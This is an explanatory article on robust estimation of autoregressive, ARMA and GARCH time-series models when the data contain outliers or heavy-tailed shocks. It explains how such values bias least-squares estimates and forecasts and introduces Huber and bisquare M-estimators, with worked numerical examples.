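# Robust Estimation of Time-Series Models under Outliers and Heavy Tails

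## Time-series models, least squares and the kinds of outlier

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as monthly inflation or the daily return on a share. Economists mostly forecast such series with linear models, in which the next value is a weighted sum of recent values plus a shock. Least squares, the usual way of estimating the weights from past data, works well when the shocks are roughly normal but can work badly when a few values are extreme. Economic data contain extreme values for many reasons, including typing errors, strikes, market crashes and pandemics. Robust estimation methods fit the same models so that a few extreme values cannot determine the result.

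### Models and forecasts

The simplest of these models is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

y_t = φ y_{t−1} + a_t

Here y_t is the series' deviation from its mean in period t, φ is a fixed coefficient, and a_t is the innovation, the new, unpredictable shock in that period. Innovations are independent and have mean zero. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the series is stationary, which means roughly that it keeps returning to its mean. With φ = 0.5, half of a shock remains after one period and a sixteenth after four.

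An autoregression of order p, AR(p), has p past values on the right-hand side:

y_t = φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + a_t

An ARMA(p, q) model also includes a weighted sum of the last q innovations:

y_t = φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + a_t + θ_1 a_{t−1} + … + θ_q a_{t−q}

(Many authors put minus signs before the θs, but the model is the same either way.) Forecasters can't observe past innovations, so they have to work them out from the series, and each one depends on all the values before it. An ARIMA model is an ARMA model for the period-to-period changes of a series instead of its level.

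A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for k series at once. Now y_t is a list of k numbers and each coefficient is a k-by-k matrix:

y_t = A_1 y_{t−1} + … + A_p y_{t−p} + u_t

In a vector autoregression, each series depends on its own past and the past of every other series, so the number of coefficients grows quickly. Five series with four lags need a hundred lag coefficients. Forecasters usually fit the equations one at a time by least squares, as described in *Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts.

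To forecast from an AR(1), take the last observed period, n, as the forecast origin. The best guess for a future innovation is zero, so the forecast for the next period is φ̂ y_n, where φ̂ is the estimated coefficient. For the period after that, the first forecast stands in for the missing value, which gives φ̂ × φ̂ y_n. Going on in this way, the forecast h steps ahead is

ŷ_{n+h} = φ̂^h y_n

The other models use the same recursion. In a VAR(1), a power of the estimated coefficient matrix replaces φ̂^h. In an ARMA model, estimated innovations replace the past innovations, and zeros replace the future ones.

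An extreme value can distort the forecast from this formula through φ̂ or through y_n. Because φ̂ is raised to a power, errors in it compound. If the true coefficient is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.8, the one-step forecast is 11% too small, but the twelve-step forecast is only about a quarter of what it should be. An outlier at or near y_n can spoil the forecast even if the coefficients are exactly right, because the optimal ARIMA forecast is a linear combination of observed values with the largest weights near the forecast origin (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, in *Forecasting*).

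### Least squares and the Gaussian likelihood

For any trial value of φ, the residual y_t − φ y_{t−1} estimates the innovation in period t. Least squares picks the φ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For the AR(1) the answer has a closed form:

φ̂ = Σ y_t y_{t−1} / Σ y_{t−1}²

Many programs maximise a Gaussian likelihood instead, which gives nearly the same estimate. If the innovations are normal with variance σ², the log density of each one is a constant minus a_t²/(2σ²). The log likelihood, taking the first value as given, is the sum of these terms over the sample, so the φ that maximises it also minimises the sum of squares.

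The innovations need not be normal, though. Stockinger and Dutter's survey *Robust Time Series Analysis* cites a 1943 theorem of Mann and Wald that, on clean data, the least-squares estimate of an autoregression is approximately normal in large samples if the innovations have a finite fourth moment.

Least squares is sensitive to outliers because it squares the residuals. A residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1. Cutting it from 10 to 9 reduces the sum by 19, so least squares can shift φ to shrink one large residual slightly, even if dozens of ordinary periods then fit slightly worse. Maximizing a normal likelihood has the same effect. Under a normal distribution, a shock of more than six standard deviations occurs about once in 500 million draws, so a φ that makes the shock look smaller raises the likelihood a great deal. Robust loss functions grow more slowly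 than the square to limit this effect.

### The kinds of outlier

*Outliers in Time Series* (A. J. Fox, 1972) introduced the basic distinction between outliers that affect only the observation where they occur (Type I) and those that also affect later observations (Type II). Statisticians now call these additive and innovation outliers, respectively. Below, x_t is the clean series, which follows the model, and y_t is the recorded series.

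An additive outlier is an error in one recorded value, such as a misplaced decimal point. The recorded series is y_t = x_t + v_t, where x_t is the clean series and v_t is the error, which is zero in most periods. The error does not affect x_t in that period or later ones. Stockinger and Dutter put the share of periods with a non-zero v_t at between 1% and 25% in practice.

With a replacement outlier the recorded value has nothing to do with the true one, as when a faulty instrument returns a fixed code. Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models*, use one formula for both cases:

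y_t = (1 − ζ_t) x_t + ζ_t w_t

The switch ζ_t is 1 in bad periods and 0 otherwise. The outlier is a replacement if w_t is independent of x_t, and additive if w_t = x_t + v_t. *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination* (Yang and Sandberg, 2026) rewrites replacement outliers as additive ones of size w_t − x_t. This is always possible, but the size of the outlier then depends on the clean value x_t.

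When the switch stays at 1 for several periods running, the result is a patch of outliers. Stockinger and Dutter's example is a recording instrument that briefly malfunctions. (Yang and Sandberg also use "patch" for the run of disturbed residuals that a single outlier can leave behind, which is a different thing.)

An innovation outlier occurs when the innovation a_t is unusually large. The recorded value is correct, and the shock affects later values through the model's dynamics.

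A level shift moves the series up or down by a fixed amount from some period onwards. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, treat it as a special case of a "temporary change", an effect that starts at size ω and is multiplied by δ each period. With δ = 0 the change is an additive outlier, and with δ = 1 it is a level shift. They recommend δ = 0.7 for the cases in between. The effect of an innovation outlier also fades, but the model's coefficients determine how fast. In some non-stationary models it never fades. Chen and Liu show that in one common ARIMA model a single innovation outlier leaves a permanent level shift.

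A short example shows how the two basic types of outlier differ. An AR(1) series with φ = 0.5 starts from zero and has an outlier of size 8 in period 4. The table gives the series and its residuals, calculated with the true φ.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean series | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Residuals | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
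| Series with additive outlier | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Residuals | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Series with innovation outlier | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Residuals | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The additive outlier changes one value of the series but two residuals. The residual in period 4 rises by 8, and the one in period 5 falls by 4 because the model predicts that half of the increase will carry over and none does. The innovation outlier changes only one residual but raises the series by 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 in successive periods. Least squares recovers φ = 0.50 from the clean series and gives 0.54 with the innovation outlier and 0.06 with the additive outlier.

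In an AR(p), one additive outlier can disturb p + 1 residuals, and in a model that includes past innovations it can disturb every later residual, as Muler and colleagues note. Definitions of innovation outliers in ARMA models differ slightly. In Chen and Liu's definition, the shock passes through the whole model, so it affects only one residual. In Yang and Sandberg's, it passes through the autoregressive part only, so it can affect later residuals indefinitely. The two definitions agree for pure autoregressions.

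We cannot always tell from the data alone which type of outlier has occurred. Agostinelli (2024), in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*, observes that in an AR(1) an additive outlier of size h produces the same series as two consecutive innovation outliers of sizes h and −φh. In the table these would be +8 and −4. The only reason to prefer the additive outlier is that one outlier is a simpler explanation than two that happen to cancel.

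When an outlier is the last observation in a series, its type cannot be determined from the series alone. Suppose the data stop at period 4. Both contaminated series then read 1, 2, 1, 8, and both give forecasts of 4, 2 and 1 for the next three periods. If the 8 was an innovation outlier, the outcomes are 3, 2 and 2, and each forecast is within 1 of the outcome. If it was a recording error, the outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, and the first forecast is too high by 5. Chen and Liu prove in general that the estimated effects of all four of their outlier types are identical at the last observation.

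### Heavy tails

So far the extreme values have been exceptions in a series that otherwise behaves. In some series they are part of the ordinary run of things. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of a value beyond x falls only as a power of x:

P(|X| > x) ≈ C x^(−α) for large x

The power α is the tail index, and a smaller α means heavier tails. With α = 3, doubling the threshold makes an exceedance eight times rarer. Under the normal distribution, going from three standard deviations to six makes it more than a million times rarer. The expected value of |X|^p is finite for p below α and infinite for p above it, so the variance is infinite when α is below 2. Squaring a variable halves its tail index, as Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) note for forecast errors in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. An error with α = 3 therefore has finite variance, but its square,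 which least squares adds up, has infinite variance.

Share returns mostly have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, studied daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2026 and found a tail index of about 3.3, with estimates between 2.4 and 4.5 at different dates. An earlier analysis of the same index, *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024), estimated 2.69 or 2.85, depending on how many of the largest losses were included. Some of this heaviness comes from changes in volatility rather than from the shocks themselves. After Li and Peng filtered out the volatility, the tail index was between about 3.2 and 7. Emerging-market exchange rates can have even heavier tails. Frederiksen and colleagues consider values between 1 and 2 realistic for them, which means infinite variance.

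The standard models for infinite variance are the stable distributions, which Paul Lévy characterised in the 1920s. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same distribution again, apart from location and scale. The symmetric ones have the characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the distribution)

E[exp(iuX)] = exp(−c|u|^α), with 0 < α ≤ 2

At α = 2 this is the normal distribution, with variance 2c, and at α = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution. For every α below 2, the tails follow a power law with index α and the variance is infinite. The dispersion c, which is the scale parameter raised to the power α, then replaces the variance as the measure of spread. *Stable Distributions* (Nolan, 2018) explains that practitioners long avoided these distributions because only the normal, Cauchy and Lévy cases have closed-form densities. Reliable software has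 since removed that obstacle.

There is also a theoretical reason to take them seriously. The central limit theorem, which makes averages approximately normal, needs a finite variance. Without one, suitably scaled sums can still converge, but to a non-normal stable distribution, and Frederiksen and colleagues prove a version of this for dependent series. The sample mean then becomes accurate more slowly. For a stable distribution with α = 1.5, halving its error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four times, and for the Cauchy distribution more data do not help.

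Extreme values arise in two situations that need to be distinguished. In the first, the data are essentially normal apart from a few bad values. The aim is to recover the model of the clean series, and the bad values carry no information about it. In the second, the innovations are heavy-tailed throughout, and the process itself produces the extremes. *Testing and estimation of the index of stability of univariate and bivariate symmetric α-stable distributions via modified Greenwood statistic* (2026) gives an example of the second situation, a VAR(1) with stable innovations for the dollar–złoty exchange rate and the price of copper, with estimates of α below 2. Deleting the extremes from such data would discard valid observations and understate the risk of further extremes.

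Innovation outliers and heavy tails can be hard to tell apart in practice. A common model for innovation outliers is the contaminated normal distribution, in which most innovations have variance σ² and a small share have a much larger variance. This distribution has finite variance, but in a sample of a few hundred observations it can look just like a heavy-tailed one.

### Measuring robustness

Statisticians compare estimators by a few standard measures, which are easiest to understand using the mean and the median. In the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, both equal 3. If the 5 is changed to 500, the mean rises to 102 while the median stays at 3.

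This protection makes an estimator less efficient on clean normal data. Efficiency is the variance of the best estimator under a stated model divided by the variance of the estimator in question. For normal data the mean is best and the median's efficiency is about 64%, so the median needs 157 observations to match the precision of the mean of 100. But if 5% of the observations come from a normal distribution with five times the standard deviation, the variance of the mean is about 29% larger than that of the median. Stockinger and Dutter report that robust statisticians usually aim for an efficiency of 90 to 95% on clean normal data and high efficiency at nearby distributions. They also show that when an autoregression has heavy-tailed innovations with finite variance, its least-squares coefficients have the same efficiency as the sample mean of independent draws from the innovation distribution,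 so the mean is a fair stand-in for least squares here.

The influence function describes how a very small share of contamination changes an estimate, depending on where the contamination lies. For the mean, the influence of a value y is y minus the mean, which grows without limit as y moves away from the mean. For the median, the influence depends only on whether y lies above or below the median, and with standard normal data it is at most about 1.25 in either direction.

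The breakdown point, which covers heavier contamination, is the smallest share of bad data that can drive an estimate to a useless value. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. A single bad value can ruin the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n in a sample of n, while the median's is one half.

Breakdown points need more care with time series. Stockinger and Dutter warn that the same estimator may have different breakdown points for isolated outliers and for patches of outliers. An estimate can also become useless without becoming very large, as when outliers push an autoregressive coefficient to zero and make it no use for forecasting. Each bad value also affects several equations. In an AR(3), each equation involves four consecutive values, so one bad value in every seventh period, 14%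 of the data, affects four equations out of seven.

A leverage point is an observation whose regressors are extreme. In an autoregression the regressors are past values of the series, so every extreme value becomes a leverage point one period later. The least-squares estimate for the AR(1) is an average of the ratios y_t / y_{t−1}, weighted in proportion to y_{t−1}². In the series with the additive outlier, the step from 8 to −1 has 89% of the weight and a ratio of −0.125, which is why the estimate was 0.06. In the series with the innovation outlier, the step from 8 to 3 has 74% of the weight, but its ratio of 0.375 is not far from the true 0.5, because the model generated the 3. The leverage from an innovation outlier makes the estimate more precise, and an estimator that discards every extreme past value loses that precision.

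## How outliers and heavy tails distort estimates and forecasts

The estimate of 0.06 in the last example came from one recording error in eight observations. A longer series has more ordinary values to dilute such an error, but it usually has more errors too, so the bias may not be smaller.

### The bias from additive outliers

Suppose the clean series x_t follows an AR(1) with coefficient φ and variance s. A share e of the recorded values carries an error with mean zero and variance v, and the errors are independent of the clean series and of each other. The least-squares estimate is the average of y_t y_{t−1} divided by the average of y_{t−1}². In a long series the errors cancel out of the numerator, because an error in one period is unrelated to anything in the next, and φs remains. They do not cancel out of the denominator, because a squared error is positive whatever its sign. The denominator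 tends to s + ev, so

φ̂ → φ × s / (s + ev)

Stockinger and Dutter give the same result. In their example, 10% of the values have errors with ten times the variance of the series, and the estimated coefficient is half its true size. Rarer outliers can also halve the estimate if they are larger. With φ = 0.8, s = 1, e = 5% and v = 20, a typical error is about four and a half times the standard deviation of the series. Then ev = 1 and the estimate tends to 0.4. A 5% share of outliers is within the 1–10% that Hella (2003), in *On robust ESACF identification of mixed ARIMA models*, cites as the usual range in routine data.

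What does this cost in forecasting? Suppose the last observation is clean. The h-step forecast is φ̂^h y_n, the best one is φ^h y_n, and the mean squared error is

s(1 − φ^{2h}) + s(φ^h − φ̂^h)²

The first term comes from innovations that arrive after the forecast origin, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second comes from using the wrong coefficient.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
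| Weight on last value with φ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Weight on last value with φ̂ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Mean squared error with φ = 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Mean squared error with φ̂ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

One step ahead, the mean squared error rises by 44%, from 0.36 to 0.52. Four steps ahead, it rises by only 18%, from 0.83 to 0.98, but the model loses more of its advantage over always forecasting the mean, which has an error of 1. At four steps, the true coefficient reduces that error by 0.17 and the estimated one by 0.02, so the outliers remove almost nine-tenths of the model's advantage, compared with a quarter at one step.

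Replacement outliers do slightly more damage for the same v, because they also wipe out true values. A product y_t y_{t−1} is informative only if both values are genuine, which happens with probability (1 − e)². The limit that Bustos (1982), in *General M-Estimates for Contaminated pth-Order Autoregressive Processes*, derives is, in the notation used here,

φ̂ → (1 − e)² φs / ((1 − e)s + ev)

Bustos also simulated 500 samples of 30 observations, replacing 10% of the values on average with draws that had nine times the variance of the series. The least-squares estimates averaged 0.24 when the true coefficient was 0.5 (the formula gives 0.23) and 0.43 when it was 0.9 (the formula gives 0.40).

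The pull towards zero depends on the errors being unrelated from one period to the next. If additive errors come in patches, products of errors enter the numerator as well. The estimate then tends to a weighted average of φ and r, where r is the correlation between errors in adjacent periods:

φ̂ → (sφ + evr) / (s + ev)

With the same share and size of errors as before, the two weights are equal. If each error lasts for two periods, r is 0.5 and the estimate tends to 0.65. If each lasts for five, r is 0.8 and the bias is zero. If each lasts for twenty, r is 0.95 and the estimate tends to 0.88, which is too high. Stockinger and Dutter report that some arrangements of additive outliers push the fitted model to the border of non-stationarity, so they put the breakdown point of least squares at zero.

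### How one bad value spreads through the equations

When an AR(p) series has an additive outlier of size ω in period T, the outlying value is the response in the equation for that period. That alone would do limited harm, because one large error is as likely to push the coefficients up as down. But in the next p equations the outlying value is a regressor, and the coefficients multiply it. The residuals for periods T to T + p therefore change by ω, −φ_1 ω, …, −φ_p ω. Least squares can shrink all of these changes except the first by moving the coefficients towards zero.

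In the AR(1) the estimate becomes

φ̂ = [Σ x_t x_{t−1} + ω(x_{T−1} + x_{T+1})] / [Σ x_{t−1}² + 2ωx_T + ω²]

The x_{T−1} in the numerator comes from the term where the outlier is the response, and the x_{T+1} from the term where it is the regressor. The ω² in the denominator comes only from the outlier's role as regressor, and it dominates when ω is large. In the earlier eight-period example, the neighbours were 1 and −1, so their contributions cancelled. The outlier of 8 therefore left the numerator at 4 but raised the denominator from 8 to 72.

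For a longer series and an outlier of ω standard deviations, the estimate is roughly φ/(1 + ω²/n). One outlier of five standard deviations among 100 observations cuts a coefficient of 0.8 to about 0.64, and one of ten cuts it to about 0.4. Peña (1984), in *Influential Observations in Time Series*, proves more generally that when an ARIMA model is written as a long autoregression, all the estimated coefficients go to zero as a single additive outlier grows, so the series looks like white noise, a sequence of unrelated draws. Peña also shows that the influence of a moderate outlier depends on both its size and the residuals just before and after it, so two equally large outliers can shift the estimates by different amounts.

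Moving-average terms make the spread worse. In an ARMA(1,1) the forecaster has to compute each residual from the one before:

â_t = y_t − φy_{t−1} − θâ_{t−1}

An additive outlier changes the residual in period T by ω and the next one by −(φ + θ)ω. Each later change is −θ times the previous one, so the effect shrinks but never reaches zero. In a pure moving average with θ = −0.8, an outlier of ten innovation standard deviations changes successive residuals by 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and eight in a row are off by more than two standard deviations. If such an outlier occurs once every twenty periods, 5% of the observations are bad but 40% of the residuals are distorted by this much. Muler and colleagues give this spread as the reason that robust estimators based on ordinary residuals are not very robust in ARMA models.

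The spread also affects the least-squares estimates. The changes in the residuals add ω²[1 + (φ + θ)²/(1 − θ²)] to the sum of squares, apart from cross-products with the ordinary residuals. This term is smallest when θ = −φ, where the autoregressive and moving-average parts cancel and the fitted model is again white noise.

### Autocorrelations and the choice of model order

A forecaster has to choose the orders p and q before estimating the model, commonly by looking at the sample autocorrelations. The lag-h autocorrelation is the correlation between the series and its own values h periods earlier. In a moving average of order q, the true autocorrelations are zero beyond lag q. In an AR(p), the partial autocorrelations, which measure the correlation left after accounting for the values in between, are zero beyond lag p. The forecaster compares the estimates with a band of about ±1.96/√n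 and keeps the lags whose estimates fall outside it.

A single additive outlier pulls every sample autocorrelation towards zero, for the same reason that it shrinks φ̂. Montañés and Ruiz (2026), in *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios*, give the formula, in which an outlier of size ω adds ω times the sum of the two observations h steps away to the numerator and ω² to the denominator. If the outlier is large enough, tests for autocorrelation never reject the null hypothesis, even when the series is autocorrelated.

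Several outliers close together have the opposite effect. According to *Robust estimation of (partial) autocorrelation* (Dürre, Fried and Liboschik, 2014), h + 1 or more outliers in a row can bring the lag-h autocorrelation arbitrarily close to one. With k equal and very large outliers in a row, k − h pairs of them are h periods apart, and in a long series the lag-h autocorrelation tends to 1 − h/k, so it takes a long patch to get close to one. At lag 1, two outliers give 0.5, five give 0.8 and twenty give 0.95. Two equal outliers a year apart in monthly data push the lag-12 value towards 0.5, which looks like a seasonal pattern. Dürre and colleagues add that each observation belongs to two pairs at any lag, so the share of bad pairs can be twice the share of bad observations.

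Differencing turns a single recording error in the level of a series into two errors of opposite sign in consecutive changes, which pushes the lag-1 autocorrelation of the changes towards −0.5. Suppose there are 100 changes with variance 1 and no true autocorrelation. A single error of 10 in the level brings the lag-1 value to about −0.33, outside the 95% band of ±0.2, and a forecaster would add a moving-average term that the clean series does not need.

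Outliers can lead a forecaster to choose a model order that is too low or too high. In the worked example the true autocorrelations are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and the scattered errors halve them to 0.4, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.20. An AR(1) with coefficient 0.4 would instead have autocorrelations of 0.4, 0.16 and 0.06, so no AR(1) fits this pattern, but an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.8 and θ = −0.5 does. With 100 observations the second partial autocorrelation, 0.19, is just inside the band, so the forecaster will probably choose an AR(1) with half the right coefficient. With several hundred observations it is clearly outside, and the forecaster adds more terms. The ARMA(1,1) recovers φ = 0.8, but because half the variance of the recorded series is error, its forecasts put a weight of only 0.3 on the latest value, even when that value is clean and the right weight is 0.8.

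Montañés and Ruiz found that ordinary autocorrelations understated dependence over time in two real series and overstated it in a third. For quarterly US economic growth, the ordinary autocorrelations gave very weak evidence of dependence, and the robust estimates gave stronger evidence. For monthly US inflation, the robust estimates were larger and died out more slowly than the ordinary ones. For daily returns on the IBEX 35, the Madrid share index, several ordinary autocorrelations were significant, which would suggest that past prices help to predict returns, but none of the robust ones were. The IBEX result is the least certain of the three because the robust estimator varies more from sample to sample on clean data, so it can miss weak autocorrelation.

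Hella concludes that forecasters should use robust methods when choosing the model, not just when estimating it. Fitting an AR(1) robustly does not help much if the clean series needs an AR(3).

### Are innovation outliers harmless?

Least squares remains consistent with innovation outliers because the model still generates the values that follow them. Its estimates therefore converge to the true coefficients as the sample grows. This holds even when the variance is infinite, and convergence is then faster than usual. Peña concludes that ARMA models are "fairly robust" to such shocks.

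When the model is correct and the series is long, heavy-tailed innovations with finite variance do not make the coefficient estimates less precise. In an AR(1), the variance of φ̂ is about σ²/(ns), where n is the length of the series, σ² is the variance of the innovations, and s = σ²/(1 − φ²) is the variance of the series. Larger innovations raise σ² and s in the same proportion, so the variance of φ̂ reduces to (1 − φ²)/n, which does not depend on the distribution of the innovations. Bustos calls this a kind of robustness.

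However, least squares does no better with innovation outliers than without them, even though the outliers make the data more informative. Bustos gives its efficiency as 1/(σ²i), where i is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a sample can locate the centre of the innovation distribution. Suppose ordinary innovations have variance 1, and 5% of all innovations are outliers with five times the standard deviation. Then σ² is 2.2, i is about 0.89 and the efficiency is about 51%, so the best estimator could match least squares with about half the data. Heavier tails can bring the efficiency arbitrarily close to zero, even for distributions that are very close to normal.

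Even when an estimator is consistent, a single large shock can distort the estimate in a short sample. Peña shows that the shock can move the estimate either way, depending on the value just before it. To a first approximation, a shock of size ω in period T shifts φ̂ by ωy_{T−1} / Σy_{t−1}². The shift is usually small because the shock carries into the values that follow, which enlarge the denominator. If y_{T−1} was one standard deviation from the mean, the shift is at most about half a standard error. But when the shock comes at the end of the sample, there are no later values to enlarge the denominator, so the shift has no limit. With φ = 0.8, 100 observations and the same y_{T−1}, a final shock of twenty innovation standard deviations moves the estimate by 0.12, or two standard errors. Forecasters who re-estimated their models in the spring of 2020 were in roughly this position.

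Innovation outliers distort the estimated mean of the series more than additive ones do. An additive outlier adds ω to the sum of the observations, while an innovation outlier adds ω + φω + φ²ω + … = ω/(1 − φ), which is 5ω when φ = 0.8. Long-range forecasts return to the estimated mean, so they are off by the full error in that estimate. Stockinger and Dutter likewise stress that, although the autoregressive coefficients are robust in this limited sense, the least-squares estimates of the mean and the innovation scale are not.

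The leverage point that follows a large shock is informative only if the series recovers from that shock in the same way as from a small one. If a strike halves output for a month and production then returns to normal at once, the low figure is accurate, but it distorts the estimate as an additive outlier would.

### Error variance and forecast intervals

Both kinds of outlier inflate the estimated error variance, which sets the width of forecast intervals. In the worked example, the recorded series has variance 2 and the fitted coefficient is 0.4, so the residual variance tends to 2 × (1 − 0.16) = 1.68, compared with a true innovation variance of 0.36. A nominal 95% interval for the next period extends 2.54 on either side of the forecast, although 1.18 would be enough with the true coefficient. If the next value is clean, it falls inside the wide interval more than 99.9% of the time.

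Forecast intervals are more sensitive to outliers than point forecasts are. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, found in several special cases that additive outliers changed the estimated intervals considerably but hardly affected the point forecasts unless the outliers fell close to the forecast origin. The 44% increase in the table came from outliers in 5% of the data. With one outlier of five standard deviations among 100 observations, φ̂ falls to 0.64 and the one-step mean squared error rises by only 7%, but the interval becomes 43% wider.

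When the innovations themselves produce the extremes, the error variance should be large, because more extremes will come, but the normal distribution has the wrong shape. With the 5% of large innovations described above, σ is 1.48 and the 95% interval extends 2.91 either side of the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the coefficients exactly. This interval contains 99.6% of the ordinary shocks but only 44% of the large ones, so it is too wide in most periods and much too narrow when a large shock occurs. If the variance is infinite, the variance estimate does not converge as the sample grows. With a tail index of 1.5, ten times as much data roughly doubles the residual variance, so the width of the interval depends on the length of the series.

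### Outliers in volatility models

Financial forecasters often model the variance as well as the level, because volatile days tend to follow each other. In a GARCH(1,1) model the variance in period t is

σ_t² = α_0 + α_1 y_{t−1}² + βσ_{t−1}²

Setting β to zero gives the ARCH(1) model, which amounts to an AR(1) for the squared observations. An outlier of size ω therefore enters the squared series as ω² and the least-squares sums as ω⁴, which makes the distortions already described more severe.

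Carnero, Peña and Ruiz, in *Effects of Outliers on the Identification and Estimation of GARCH Models*, work out the effects of outliers that change the recorded return but not the underlying volatility. One very large outlier drives the least-squares estimate of α_1 in an ARCH(1) to about zero and hides real changes in volatility. Two in a row drive it to about 0.5, three to 0.66 and four to 0.75, whatever the true value. Their signs do not matter, because the model uses squared returns. Since the true α_1 in financial data rarely exceeds 0.3, a short patch of outliers usually makes volatility look more predictable than it is.

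Outliers that create false volatility clusters can be much smaller than those that hide real ones. Carnero and colleagues simulated series of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 observations with constant variance and applied a standard 5% test for changing volatility. Two consecutive outliers of five standard deviations made the test reject constant variance almost every time at all three lengths. In series with real GARCH effects, a single outlier had to exceed about ten standard deviations before the test lost nearly all its power at 500 and 1,000 observations. At 5,000 observations, the outlier had to exceed thirteen standard deviations to weaken the test at all.

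An isolated outlier can also create a false volatility cluster if the forecaster first fits an autoregression. Carnero and colleagues cite work by Van Dijk and others in which tests on the residuals of such a model found changing volatility too often. This happens because one additive outlier also affects the equations for later observations, leaving at least two large residuals in a row.

Maximum likelihood estimates that assume normal shocks are also sensitive to outliers. In simulations with one outlier of fifteen standard deviations in 500 observations, the estimates of α_1 ranged from 0 to 1. A single outlier left the ARCH(1) estimates almost unaffected when the likelihood used Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Earlier studies of the GARCH(1,1), summarised by Carnero and colleagues, found that one outlier biases α_1 towards zero and that its effect on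 the persistence of volatility varies with the sample size.

Heavy tails undermine these tests even when there are no outliers. The usual critical values assume that the returns have a finite eighth moment, which requires a tail index above 8. The daily S&P 500 losses that Li and Peng studied have a tail index below 8, even after changes in volatility are filtered out.

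## M-estimators for autoregressions and ARMA models

An M-estimator replaces the squared residuals of least squares with a loss that grows more slowly. This limits the effect of large residuals but not of extreme regressors, and much of the later work on robust autoregressions tries to limit both.

### Loss functions and reweighted least squares

For an AR(1) with residuals r_t = y_t − φ y_{t−1}, an M-estimator picks the φ that minimises

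Σ ρ(r_t / s)

Here ρ is the loss function and s is a robust scale of the residuals, so the result does not depend on the units of measurement. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimating equation

Σ ψ(r_t / s) y_{t−1} = 0

where ψ is the derivative of ρ. An AR(p) has one such equation for each lag. Least squares is the case ρ(u) = u²/2 and ψ(u) = u. Least absolute deviations (LAD) is the case ρ(u) = |u|, where ψ(u) is just the sign of u.

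The most common robust choice is Huber's loss, which is quadratic in the middle and linear in the tails:

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ c, and c|u| − c²/2 if |u| > c

Its ψ equals u up to c and then stays at c. With the usual c = 1.345, a standardised residual of 100 therefore counts no more than one of 2. Tukey's bisquare loss goes further and levels off completely:

ρ(u) = (c²/6)[1 − (1 − u²/c²)³] if |u| ≤ c, and c²/6 if |u| > c

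The bisquare's ψ is u(1 − u²/c²)² for |u| ≤ c and zero otherwise, so residuals beyond c have no effect. Statisticians call such a ψ redescending because its magnitude rises and then falls back to zero as the residual grows. NCSS's software manual *Robust Regression* uses a tuning constant of 1.345 for Huber's loss and 4.685 for the bisquare. According to *psi functions*, the documentation of an R package, 4.685 gives 95% efficiency under normal errors.

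Neither loss has a closed-form solution, but the estimating equation looks like that of weighted least squares if we define the weight w(u) = ψ(u)/u. Huber's weight is 1 up to c and c/|u| beyond it. The bisquare weight is (1 − u²/c²)² up to c and zero beyond it. The weights depend on the residuals, which depend on φ, so programs alternate between them. Pasquier (2026), in *Robust Regression*, sets out the procedure, known as iteratively reweighted least squares:

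1. Fit the model by least squares, with all weights equal to 1.
2. Compute the residuals and their robust scale.
3. Divide each residual by the scale and compute its new weight.
4. Refit by weighted least squares, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

The default scale in SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* is the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, which equals the standard deviation for normal data. Pasquier subtracts the median of the residuals before taking absolute values.

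For the eight-period series with the innovation outlier (1, 2, 1, 8, 3, 2, 2, 0.5), least squares gives φ̂ = 0.540 and the residuals 1, 1.46, −0.08, 7.46, −1.32, 0.38, 0.92 and −0.58. Their median absolute value is 0.96, so s is 1.42 and Huber's cut-off is 1.345 × 1.42 = 1.91. Seven residuals are smaller than this in absolute value and keep a weight of 1. The residual of 7.46 gets a weight of 1.91/7.46 = 0.26. The seven equations with full weight contribute 39 to the numerator and 86 to the denominator, and the outlier's equation contributes 0.26 × 8 and 0.26 × 1. The new estimate is 41.05/86.26 = 0.476. Another round lowers the weight to 0.24 and the estimate to 0.474, where it stays. The bisquare gives the large residual no weight and settles at 0.45.

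With s held fixed, Huber's loss has a single minimum. The bisquare loss can have several, so the estimate may depend on the starting point. *Robust Simulation-Based Estimation of ARMA Models* (de Luna and Genton, 2001) uses a program that can start with Huber's weights and switch to the bisquare for the last iterations.

### What robustness costs in efficiency

If the recorded series really does follow the model, an M-estimator of an autoregression has the same efficiency relative to least squares as the matching estimator of a simple average has relative to the mean. Muler and colleagues prove this for ARMA models with finite-variance innovations. The variance of least squares divided by that of the M-estimator is

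σ² E[ψ′(a/s)]² / (s² E[ψ(a/s)²])

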